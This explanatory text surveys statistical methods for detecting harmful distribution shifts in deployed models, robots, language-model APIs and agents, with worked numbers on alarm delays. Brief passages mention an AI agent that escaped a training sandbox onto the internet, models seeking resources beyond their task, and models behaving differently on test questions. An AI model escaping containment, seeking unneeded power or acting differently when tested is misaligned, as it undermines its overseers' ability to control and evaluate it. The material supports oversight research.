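Labelling every prediction is often too expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones from a helper model. They estimate the deployed model's error as

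η × (synthetic error on unlabelled inputs) + (true error on labelled inputs) − η × (synthetic error on labelled inputs).

The synthetic error is the deployed model's error rate according to the helper's labels, and η sets how much the estimate relies on them. Suppose η is 1 and the synthetic error is 20% on the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled inputs, the synthetic error is 22% but the true error is 26%. The synthetic error is 4 points too low on the labelled inputs, so the estimate adds 4 points to the 20%, giving 24%. This correction removes the helper's bias on average, however bad the helper is, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

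The helper makes the estimate more precise when the synthetic losses correlate strongly with the true ones. With one labelled input for every 15 unlabelled ones and the best value of η, a correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance by 60%, as if the developer had 2.5 times as many labels. A correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only 23%. The monitor estimates the best η from recent data.

In the experiments, the gain in speed was modest. Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The model's average error passed the allowed level at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. Monitors of this kind also need hard-to-verify assumptions about how well the model's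 confidence matches its accuracy.

They also monitored a small language model that answered questions from standard tests. From step 200 it received questions that it could not answer correctly. Its average error since the start passed the allowed level at step 280, but the alarm came at about step 500, or step 530 with the true labels alone. By step 500, at 16 questions per step, the model had received about 4,800 questions since the change. Better helpers shortened the wait, from an average alarm time of step 509 with the weakest of five to step 450 with GPT-4.1. These results use the default limit of 25% on the probability of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would delay the alarms further.

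### Adapting to mild shifts

A monitor can also correct for a mild shift and raise an alarm only when the correction fails. WATCH, a method by Prinster and colleagues, monitors a model that gives prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value in, say, 90% of cases. It is a conformal test martingale built from bets on the ranks of the model's errors, so it also needs true labels.

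When the inputs change, WATCH reweights the earlier errors to match the new inputs. On the ageing ward, where the share of patients over 80 rises from 20% to 30%, each stored patient over 80 would count 1.5 times and each younger one 0.875 times. If the model's errors at each age haven't changed, the reweighted ranks are again spread evenly, and the bettor gains nothing. In practice, WATCH estimates the weights as data arrive, using a classifier that learns to separate stored inputs from new ones.

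A second martingale monitors only the inputs. It starts the reweighting when it detects a change, and it also helps explain an alarm. If both martingales have detected a change, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to work, while a change detected only by the main one is likely a concept shift.

In a test on medical-spending data, intervals contained the true value more often after the inputs changed, so the shift was harmless or even helpful. An ordinary conformal martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH raised none, and it narrowed the intervals while keeping them reliable. On CIFAR-10 photographs with added brightness, WATCH raised no alarm at the mild and medium levels but did at the strongest, when about 70% of the images were corrupted.

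WATCH defines harm differently from Podkopaev and Ramdas. If the model predicts less accurately for patients over 80, the ageing ward increases its overall error, and a monitor that tracks this error should eventually raise an alarm. WATCH could instead widen the prediction intervals without raising an alarm, because they would still contain the true value at the intended rate. Doctors who rely on the intervals would know how uncertain each prediction is, but those who look only at the predictions would get no warning that these had become less accurate overall.

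Prinster and colleagues later had to add an assumption to their theory. The first four versions of the paper stated that the weighted p-values are independent if the weights are correct, and the false-alarm guarantee depends on that independence. They then found a counterexample with three observations, in which every p-value has the right distribution but the third depends on the second. The corrected theorem assumes "bag sufficiency", which means each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Patients who arrive independently of one another satisfy this assumption, so the correction does not affect the paper's experiments. An agent's steps usually don't satisfy it, because each step depends on the one just before it. The guarantee also requires correct weights, so a poor estimate of them could itself cause an alarm.

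The team measured how many observations each method needed, on average over 200 runs, to detect a concept shift. The single tests were limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the restarted tests had an average run length of 20,000.

| Data | WATCH, single test | Risk tracking, single test | WATCH, restarted | Risk tracking, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
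| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

When each method ran as a single test, WATCH detected shifts more than three times as fast as risk tracking. With restarts, the gap almost disappeared on two of the three datasets, so much of the difference seems to arise because a single risk tracker keeps counting its earlier observations. The rest may arise because the risk tracker recorded only whether each interval contained the true value, while WATCH used the rank of each error. A conformal martingale without reweighting was as fast as WATCH, so reweighting reduces unnecessary alarms without speeding up necessary ones. Restarted risk tracking also takes much more computation, because its total grows with the square of the number of observations.

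### Robots that monitor their own costs

A robot can often measure its own performance without human labels. A camera or force sensor can show whether an arm has lifted a cup, and a drone can record how close it came to an obstacle. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) turn such measurements into a score between 0 and 1 for each episode, where higher is worse, and test whether the average score is higher than it should be.

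They first train the robot in a way that gives a guaranteed upper bound B on its average cost in environments like those used for training. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which adds to the average training cost a margin that shrinks with more training environments and grows as training moves the policy away from its starting point. After n episodes in new environments with an average cost of A, the p-value is at most

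exp(−2n (A − B)²)

if A is greater than B. The robot raises an alarm when this is below 0.05. A second test subtracts a margin for chance from A and raises an alarm if the result is still greater than B. Neither test reacts to new colours or lighting unless they make the robot perform worse.

Farid and colleagues trained an arm to pick up mugs and computed a bound of 0.1, with a cost of 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a successful one. When they gave it bowls instead, both tests raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and after three on a real arm. Neither test raised an alarm for mugs like those in training. A few trials can be enough because the formula gives a p-value of at most 0.034 when three of four grasps fail (A is 0.75), and at most 0.008 when all of the first three fail.

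These numbers come from checking the result after every grasp, but the guarantee applies only to a number of trials fixed in advance, so a robot that checks continually needs an anytime-valid test. On the other hand, the formula is cautious because it must hold for any costs between 0 and 1. If grasps either succeed or fail and the true failure rate is 10%, the exact probability of at least three failures in four is 0.004.

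The arm became less reliable when the team placed mugs over a wider area. Both tests raised an alarm on the real arm when the area was 0.5 metres wide, and in simulation at 0.4 and 0.5 metres.

For a drone that flies between obstacles, the cost rises from 0 to 1 as its closest approach falls from 50 centimetres to zero. Farid and colleagues varied the number of obstacles and the gaps between them in simulation and tested groups of ten environments. The tests never classified a harmful change as harmless or the reverse, but they often returned "unknown" when the change in cost was small. With ten flights, an alarm at the 5% level requires A to exceed B by about 0.39, which corresponds to flying about 19 centimetres closer to obstacles. With 100 flights, 0.12 would be enough. Two detectors based on the outputs of the drone's network detected harmful changes about as well, but they also reacted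 to changes that didn't affect its flying. The team also flew a real drone in wind and with different densities of obstacles, and reports that a handful of trials was enough across its examples.

The method can also give evidence that performance has not become worse, which a two-sample test does not do just by failing to detect a shift. The average cost in deployment must fall clearly below a guaranteed lower bound on the training cost. This is impossible for a robot that almost never fails, because its lower bound is zero or less and costs cannot be negative.

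### Early warnings and relevant ones

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore harmless shifts, because distributions change all the time and every unnecessary alarm costs money and delays work. The main objection is that a performance monitor can react only after the model has made mistakes.

The ward with ageing patients shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model is wrong for 30% of patients over 80 and 10% of younger ones, and the share over 80 suddenly rises from 20% to 50%. The overall error rate then rises from 14% to 20%. With 100 admissions a week and a large reference sample, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on age will almost certainly detect the change in the first week. A test of the error rate needs about 330 labelled patients for 90% power, even if the hospital knows the old rate exactly and tolerates no increase. If outcomes take two weeks to become known,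 the alarm comes after more than five weeks. If the hospital tolerates an increase of 5 points, the test must distinguish an error rate of 20% from 19%, which takes more than 13,000 patients.

But the age test would raise the same alarm if the model were equally accurate for patients of all ages. With a large enough batch, it would also detect a rise from 20% to 21%, which would increase the error by only 0.2 points. Staff who receive many such alarms may stop investigating them.

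Some performance measures worsen before serious damage occurs. The drone's cost function rises when it flies too close to an obstacle, so an alarm can come before the first crash. A failed grasp also does little harm if the bowl stays on the table. In these cases, waiting for a performance monitor to gather evidence is much less harmful than it would be if every failure were a missed diagnosis.

A shift can also make a model worse for a small group without changing its overall error, if the model becomes slightly better for everyone else. A developer can track the error of each important group separately, but labels for small groups accumulate slowly, and testing many groups requires stricter thresholds.

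The two kinds of monitor work best together, with different responses to their alarms. A shift in the inputs is a good reason to collect labels, which costs less than retraining a model or taking it out of use. The developer can label the inputs that look least like the training data, as Rabanser and colleagues do, to find out what may be going wrong. Labelling a random sample as well measures how much the overall error has risen. The developer also has to keep labelling some random inputs when the input monitor raises no alarm, to catch concept shifts.

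## Testing language models for changed behaviour

In most of the examples so far, the data changed while the model stayed the same. A language model accessed over the internet can change too, because its provider may retrain it, edit its system prompt or move it to other hardware without telling anyone. Bugs can also change its behaviour. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

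Two-sample tests work on text once the developer has converted it to numbers or chosen a kernel that compares texts directly. How to interpret an alarm depends on which texts the developer compares.

### Prompts, answers and action logs

If a two-sample test comparing new prompts with old ones rejects the null hypothesis, people are asking for different things or phrasing their requests differently. The model may not have changed, and it may handle the new requests as well as the old ones.

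A two-sample test can compare a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts before and after a date. Because the prompts are fixed, users don't affect the result, so a rejection means that the weights, sampling settings, system prompt or servers have changed. It doesn't show which of these changed or whether the answers got worse.

When a two-sample test compares an agent's action logs from two periods, it may reject because the agent has changed, or because its tasks, its tools or the websites it visits have changed. Comparing a model's answers from live use has the same problem. Suppose a model refuses 2% of programming questions and 20% of medical ones. If the medical share of questions rises from 10% to 30%, the overall refusal rate rises from 3.8% to 7.4%, even though the model responds to each question as it did before.

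A developer can rule out a change in the users as the cause by rerunning a fixed set of prompts, or by giving the same recent prompts to the old and new versions of the model if the old one still runs. They can also use the context-aware test of Cobb and Van Looveren, with the topic as the context. Separating topics also helps to find faults limited to particular topics. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild fall in quality on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, while one that tested each topic separately did, with the same number of expensive quality checks.

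A fixed set of prompts can miss a change that affects only requests unlike any in the set. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, therefore recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one.

### Betting on behaviour scores

Richter and colleagues call the second comparison behavioural shift auditing. They reduce each answer to a behaviour score between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. For every prompt, the test scores one answer from the original model (b) and one from the current model (b′), then updates a bettor's wealth W:

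Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

The function φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier scores. When ε = 0, this is the betting game of Pandeva and colleagues, which tests for any change in the distribution of scores.

A positive ε lets the developer tolerate small changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two score distributions as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the chosen type can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, each bet multiplies wealth by at most (1 + ε)/e^ε on average, which is never more than 1, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds. With ε = 0.0038, dividing by e^ε shrinks wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts, and only a larger difference between the models can offset that.

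The team created models with a known change by fine-tuning Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 unsafe answers. They tested ten checkpoints of each model against the original, using an automatic toxicity score and a tolerance of zero. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected a change in almost 80% of runs even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds, for checkpoints further from the original.

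When both sets of answers came from the same original model, false-alarm rates stayed below 5% for all three models. In a further check, the test raised no false alarms on nine of the ten Llama checkpoints and raised them in 8% of runs on the other. Each of these rates comes from only 24 runs. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would raise no alarms in that many runs about 8% of the time, so the proof is better evidence of the guarantee than these measurements are.

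The team also repeated a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch. It raised false alarms in two of 24 runs for two of the models, too few to show much. Li got clearer results by repeating a z-test after every new score, which Li describes as the industry default. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Richter and colleagues wanted the tolerance to reflect a change that an auditor would accept, so they based it on how much different sampling settings changed Llama's toxicity scores, which gave ε = 0.0038. They then fine-tuned Llama on five groups of tasks that mostly had nothing to do with toxicity, such as mathematics and translation. All five versions became more toxic, and the test detected the change in each version in every run of 4,000 prompts. One version became more toxic than a version tuned to refuse less often. For another, the test raised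 false alarms in three of 24 runs at two of the larger tolerances, which would happen about 12% of the time if the true false-alarm rate were 5%.

How strict the test is depends on the change used to set its tolerance. In a second use, the team tolerated changes in translation quality up to the size of the one caused by adding worked examples to the prompt. For the small Llama model, this effect was slight, and the test distinguished the model from Aya, a multilingual model of the same size, in nearly every run after 100 prompts. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the examples raised the translation score from 0.079 to 0.121. The test then failed to flag a larger version of Aya that scored 0.123, which is 55% better than Llama without examples. A stated tolerance is also approximate, because the distance is hard to estimate. In one case study, the estimates kept rising as the network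 trained on more data.

### Comparing whole answers

A toxicity score can't reveal that a model has started to write worse code. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text of the answers instead. It uses MMD, the kernel distance between two samples, with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. For example, "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" match at two positions.

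In simulations, the team used 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten answers per prompt from each version, each up to 50 tokens long. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantisation and watermarking, two changes that providers might make. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking adjusts word choice so that the provider can later recognise its own text. Power was much lower against the mildest quantisation, to 16 bits. Fine-tuning on programming examples also changed the answers to Wikipedia prompts, and the test detected it more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples.

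Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each being one company's service for one model. Nine companies ran them in the summer of 2024, using four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed both from the full-precision weights and from the 16-bit version. The team repeated each test ten times at the 1% level and required at least half of the repeats to reject, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the failures. Eleven endpoints failed, or 35%. Each audit cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses this.)

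An endpoint can fail the test without having become worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two versions explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Sometimes the distance was large even though both versions got nearly everything wrong, because their wrong answers differed.

The kernel also cannot detect some changes, because the distance depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose a model used to answer "Paris, France" half the time and "Rome, Italy" the other half, and now answers "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France" equally often. Every word is as common in its position as before, so the distance is zero. Real changes to a model would rarely cancel out exactly. An embedding of the whole answer could distinguish the old answers from the new ones, but it might place "transfer £100" very close to "transfer £1,000".

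### Cheaper signals from a single token

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) test the logarithms of these probabilities, which some APIs return for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. They send the prompt "x" several times, requesting one token each time. The test statistic is the absolute difference between the mean log-probabilities of two versions of the model, averaged over tokens. Shuffling the responses between the versions gives the p-value. The test needs repeated requests because log-probabilities vary even when the prompt is identical, partly because servers process each request together with other users' requests.

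On 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, the method ranked an altered model above an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for accuracy on 100 algebra questions and 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the method's clearest advantage is its price. Testing once an hour for a year would cost $0.14 with the method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Gao's test.

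The team monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Nobody knows how many were real, and the two providers that replied to questions declined to give details. The alarm rule was strict, requiring a jump of 12 standard deviations above the recent average, but it could miss slow drift because it compared each day with the one before. One alarm apparently came from a superficial change in how the provider turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. The method also can't be used on most models, because it needs log-probabilities and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on a large marketplace returned them.

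The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues describes a method that uses only the tokens a model returns. When the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, a model should always pick the most likely token, so most prompts give the same reply even after a small change to the model. The exceptions are prompts for which two tokens are almost tied. Rounding and server noise then determine which token the model picks, and a tiny change in the weights can break the tie. The team collects 50 reference replies to each of five such prompts, then three new replies to each. If the ties were exact and the model had not changed, all three new replies to a prompt would agree a quarter of the time, but this would happen for all five prompts only about one time in a thousand.

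Daily checks with this method on 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a larger, newer one. Tied prompts are specific to each model, so the developer has to find new ones after a replacement. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints.

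A handful of requests is too few to reliably detect a fault like Anthropic's. If the fault affects 16% of requests, a batch of 15 would typically contain only two or three faulty answers. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on any single score would need about 70 answers to have a 50% chance of raising an alarm, even if every faulty answer scored worse than every sound one.

### Randomness, settings and the scorer

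Two sets of answers from the same model will differ because the model can answer the same request in different ways. *RADE* measures drift as the share of requests whose type of outcome changes between versions, for example from answering to passing the request to a human. This measure cannot detect a change in the content of an answer, and it can register drift when the model has not changed. If an agent answers each request with 90% probability and otherwise passes it to a human, two runs of the same version will disagree on about 18% of requests.

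In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measures the noise between samples by sampling every model twice. The experiments used 30 questions, each paraphrased six ways, about whether a model would seek resources or powers that its task doesn't need. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 percentage points in their share of acceptable answers. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the automatic scorer, so adding questions would improve precision more than a better scorer would. Kaplan treats the sample size as 30 questions rather than 180 paraphrases, because answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to agree.

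Kaplan then fine-tuned the model Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. In a preliminary run, the average score over seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although self-interested answers had clearly become more common. Whether step-by-step reasoning was switched on mattered even more. With reasoning on, a model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful gave acceptable answers 1.2 points less often than one trained only on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, it was 30 points worse. An audit with reasoning on would have missed the change, which would have appeared when an operator turned reasoning off to save money. Even with the right settings, a model that recognises test questions may behave differently on them. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results but could not rule it out.

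The scorer can drift too, since it is often another company's language model. To detect this, Li keeps a set of answers with human scores and has the scorer regrade them periodically. Changes to the monitored product can't affect these stored answers, so a shift in their scores must come from the scorer. Li tested the method by replacing one Gemini scorer with another, which raised average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 stored answers, one of them regraded for every five new items, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 stored answers regraded a quarter as often, it detected the replacement in only four of 60 runs on each dataset. Richter and colleagues largely avoid the problem by scoring the original and current models' answers together, but their method requires continued access to the original model.

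### Logs from language-model agents

There is still little evidence about drift in deployed language-model agents, and few studies run a test with a known false-alarm rate on logs from real use. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes an index that combines 12 measures. The index uses a chi-squared statistic to compare how often agents call each tool in successive windows, edit distance to measure changes in the order of calls, and embeddings to compare the agents' outputs for equivalent inputs. To use such an index as a test, a developer would need to set a threshold using data from periods in which nothing had changed.

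The chi-squared statistic needs particular care because calls within one run, like the steps of a robot's episode, are not independent. With two tools, 50 calls per run and a correlation of only 0.1 between any two calls in a run, treating the calls as independent in a test at the 5% level would produce a false alarm about 42% of the time. When a run involves several agents, even counting each agent as a separate sample can be wrong. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) treats the whole run as one sample because agents in the same run share a history and influence one another.

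Other work on agents classifies single cases. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) judges individual prompts to detect drift in an agent's persona. *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) inserted five kinds of artificial fault into 1,918 records of household tasks, such as moving an object the agent needed later or making the agent repeat an action. It then trained classifiers to identify which part of the system had drifted and who or what was responsible. The classifiers scored about 0.70 for the part and 0.85 for the responsible party, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score much lower. The records came from expert demonstrations, not from a deployed language-model agent, and the classifiers learned from labelled examples of the same five faults. A two-sample test needs no such examples and could detect a fault nobody had anticipated, but someone would then have to read the logs to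 find out what the fault was.

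## Whether the alarm comes in time to pause an agent

An alarm prevents harm only if the total delay between the shift and halting the agent is shorter than the time the shift takes to do damage. That delay includes the time the monitor needs to gather evidence and compute the test, and the time people or software need to decide what to do and halt the agent.

Computing the test is usually the fastest step. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a few hundred episodes takes a fraction of a second, and even for their learned test, Kübler and colleagues limit training to five minutes. Deciding whether to pause the agent can take much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes rules for the company's own training and evaluation runs, where alerts come from monitoring individual runs rather than from two-sample tests. OpenAI aims to issue an alert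 within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. *Control Room*, a system for stopping models across OpenAI's research computers, halts their output within 35 seconds of the decision.

On that schedule, about an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the halt, nearly all of it before anyone decides to stop the model. The delay can be longer in practice. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Requiring staff to pause the agent when in doubt at least limits how long they can spend deciding.

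### Why more agents do not mean less harm

If a shift creates a gap of 0.1, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs 309 independent episodes to have a roughly even chance of raising an alarm. If each episode lasts ten minutes, one agent takes about 51 hours to produce them, while a hundred agents working in parallel take about half an hour.

But the agents complete the same number of episodes between the shift and the alarm in both cases. If each episode has a 1% chance of causing harm, the operator should expect 309 × 0.01, or about three, harmful episodes before the alarm. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁹, or about 96%, whether the wait is two days or half an hour. For 90% power, the test needs about 600 episodes, of which about six would be harmful on average.

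At this rate, the alarm would have to come within five episodes to keep the chance of any harm below 5%. Some tests can be that fast when the shift is large. Greenberg and Mannor's test often took only a few episodes, and Farid and colleagues' detector raised an alarm after a robot arm had made three or four grasps. Detectron, which tests inputs instead of episodes, often needed only 10 or 20 inputs. If a test needs 309 episodes, the chance of any harm stays below 5% only if harm occurs in fewer than about one episode in 6,000.

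A large fleet also makes slow decisions more harmful. While staff spend an hour on an alarm, 100 agents complete 600 more episodes and do harm in about six of them, twice as many as before the alarm. A single agent completes six more episodes in that hour, with a 6% chance of harm. An operator with a large fleet should put more effort into deciding quickly, or let software pause the agents while people investigate.

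Pooling episodes from many agents helps only if the same shift affects most of them. If one robot in a hundred has a dirty camera, its episodes make up 1% of the pooled batch, so the gap is at most 0.01, which is too small for the test to detect reliably with 10,000 reference episodes. The operator has to test that robot's episodes separately, which takes longer.

### Guessing which episode is newer

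*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a test martingale for robots that repeat the same task. After each episode, the monitor gives a neural network that episode and a randomly chosen stored one, in random order, and the network predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, the two episodes are exchangeable, so the network is right half the time no matter how it was trained. If it keeps predicting correctly, the distribution has probably shifted.

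The developer divides the stored episodes into three sets. The first is a random sample that the network never trains on, and each new episode is paired with one from this set. The second holds older episodes and the third holds more recent ones. The network learns to tell these two sets apart, without manual labels. After each guess, the new episode joins the more recent set and the network trains a little more, which lets it learn to recognise a shift that was not in the stored data. In the team's runway experiments, an update took less than two seconds on a laptop.

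The monitor converts the guesses into a score

Mₙ = e^(t Sₙ) / (½ + ½eᵗ)ⁿ,

where Sₙ is the number of correct guesses among the first n, and the team sets t to 1. Each correct guess then multiplies the score by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. These factors average 1, so the score is a fair bet while nothing changes, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The monitor raises an alarm at 100. Strictly, this guarantee requires a fresh stored episode for every guess, as in the betting game of Pandeva and colleagues.

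The formula shows how fast an alarm can come. Twelve correct guesses in a row bring the score to about 95, so a network that is always right needs 13 episodes. For a network that is right 80% of the time, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.8 × 0.380 − 0.2 × 0.620 = 0.180

per episode. The logarithm of 100 is 4.605, so the alarm takes about 26 episodes. At 62%, the gains and losses cancel, and the score has no upward trend. An alarm can then come only through a lucky run of guesses. A network that is right 60% of the time raises an alarm in fewer than half of all runs, however long the monitor watches, even though 60% is clear evidence of a shift in a large enough sample.

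A smaller t makes the monitor more sensitive to weak shifts but slower to detect strong ones. With t = 0.5, the break-even point falls from 62% to 56%, and the score reaches 100 after about 158 episodes if the network is right 62% of the time. If the network is always right, it takes 22 episodes instead of 13. With a very large t, each correct guess would nearly double the score, so seven correct guesses could be enough, but a single wrong guess would erase almost all of the score.

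If each episode has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm before the alarm is 12% when the alarm takes 13 episodes and 23% when it takes 26.

### Alarms before failure

Luo and colleagues tested the monitor in a flight simulator, on an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. They simulated 1,000 taxi runs between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. and used one image from each. The stored images came from mornings and afternoons, and the monitor received the evening images in order as the light faded. The two competing methods in the table are conformal martingales, which score each image by its distance from the nearest stored one. The averages are over 100 trials.

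| Monitor | Evening runs before the alarm | Average time of the alarm | Trials without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 5:12 p.m. | 0 |
| Conformal martingale on learned features | 37.44 | 5:30 p.m. | 1 |
| Conformal martingale on raw images | 161.18 | 7:25 p.m. | 34 |

In a separate simulation, an aircraft whose vision network had learned only from morning images consistently failed to stay on course after about 6:20 p.m. Recency prediction therefore gave 68 minutes' warning, while the martingale on raw images raised its alarm about an hour too late. The team recorded the monitors' images with an aircraft steered using its true position, so that a monitor couldn't raise its alarm just because the aircraft had already left the runway and its camera showed hangars.

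The average of 14.45 is close to the minimum of 13, so the network must have guessed right almost every time, although the early evening images look much like the afternoon ones. The 68 minutes of warning depend on how busy the runway is. The simulation had 361 evening runs in five hours, or more than one a minute. If an aircraft taxied only once every ten minutes, the 13th run would not happen until 7 p.m., and even perfect guesses would produce an alarm 40 minutes after the failures began. An airport that took an hour to decide would use up nearly all of the 68 minutes.

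When nothing had changed, the monitor raised two false alarms in 300 trials, in line with the guarantee of at most 1%. It took much longer to detect weak shifts than strong ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it detected a change in brightness after 21 images on average but took 313 to detect compression that is hard to see at that size. The team points out that such a mild shift may also leave more time before anything goes wrong.

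They also tested a real robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and imitates a spacecraft docking. It had to reach a position in front of a printed target within 20 seconds. After 30 normal episodes, the team began adding a white strip over the target after each docking to simulate paint chipping off from repeated contact. The monitor raised an alarm at episode 21 of this phase, and the robot first failed at episode 30. Neither conformal martingale raised an alarm before the failure. This appears to be a single run, so it shows that an alarm can come in time but not how often it will.

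A monitor that only counted successful dockings would have detected no problem until episode 30. Luo and colleagues compare such cases to a bolt that slowly loosens, holds for a long time and then falls out. Well-designed systems are more likely to fail this way, because they compensate for small errors and so hide them until several build up at once.

### Sudden shifts and irreversible actions

Both successes came from gradual shifts, where the evidence accumulated while the agent still worked. The same team also simulated a camera knocked slightly askew. The monitor detected the shift in all 100 trials, after an average of 21.8 taxi runs, and raised no false alarms in 100 trials with a straight camera. But the vision system failed consistently with the crooked camera, so the aircraft would have gone off course on about 20 runs before the alarm if nothing else had stopped it.

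According to the paper, the method is meant to inform decisions about later deployments, not to trigger a safety intervention within an episode. The monitor always needs several episodes, because one unusual episode may just be a rare event. It could still help after a fast change if many robots collect data at once and the change doesn't make them fail immediately.

Whether an action can be undone matters as much as how fast the shift arrives. Suppose an agent makes one payment per episode, and the bank can recall a payment for 24 hours. If a single agent needs 51 hours to produce 309 episodes, about 165 of its payments are already final when the alarm comes. With 100 agents, the alarm comes after half an hour, and the bank can still recall every payment. Adding agents lets the operator reverse more of the wrong payments, although it does not reduce the number made before the alarm.

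An operator can also gain time by holding consequential actions in a queue. With 100 agents, a test with 90% power needs about an hour of episodes. Allowing another half hour for a decision, payments held for an hour and a half should limit the damage from a detected shift to a small amount. For actions that cannot wait, such as a robot's grip on a glass, the operator needs a check on each action or episode as it happens.

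### Forecasting failure within an episode

Much of the recent work on this problem concerns robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their failures often show up in the movements. *ActProbe* (2026) measures how large a robot's planned movements are and how far its latest plan departs from the one it made a moment earlier, and it raises alerts before a failure becomes visible. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a detector that reliably catches many failures, including dangerous behaviour, with another that can react earlier because it does not need to wait for erratic movements. The system raises an alarm if either detector does.

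A monitor that reacts to a robot's movements can prevent the next action but not the one already under way. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts the consequences of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. If the prediction is accurate, this is the most useful kind of warning for an irreversible action.

Researchers also have to define "in time". *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) counts a detection only if it comes no later than the failure, and sets joint limits on false alarms and early misses. Many evaluations give credit for an alarm at any point in an episode. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be misleading, because robot trials usually stop when the robot succeeds but continue to a time limit when it fails. In one pair of real trials in which a robot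 pushed a chair, the success ended at step 16 and the failure at step 48. A timer that raises an alarm at step 24 would classify both correctly without using any data from the robot.

The team ran such a clock against FIPER, a published failure monitor, on five robot tasks. They compared balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that don't. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four tasks, and on one, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block, it scored 97% against 71%. The best balanced accuracy any clock can reach is

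½ (1 + D⁺),

where D⁺ is a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between the lengths of successful and failed episodes. In 816 new simulated episodes, changing only the rule for when an episode stops raised the clock's score from 50% to 96.5%.

The clock did worse when the score gave less credit for late alarms, and was then never significantly better than FIPER. Some monitors may therefore provide information that elapsed time does not. But Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that these monitors give useful warning of a failure's onset, or that intervening when they raise an alarm improves the outcome.

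Failure monitors are models, so distribution shift affects them too. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms controlled by four vision-language-action models. A monitor trained on one task gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 62% of the time on that task. After the robot switched to another task or another version of its model, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. A monitor that kept learning from whether each run succeeded reached 66%. It was no better than the fixed monitor in the first ten runs after a switch and outperformed it only after that.

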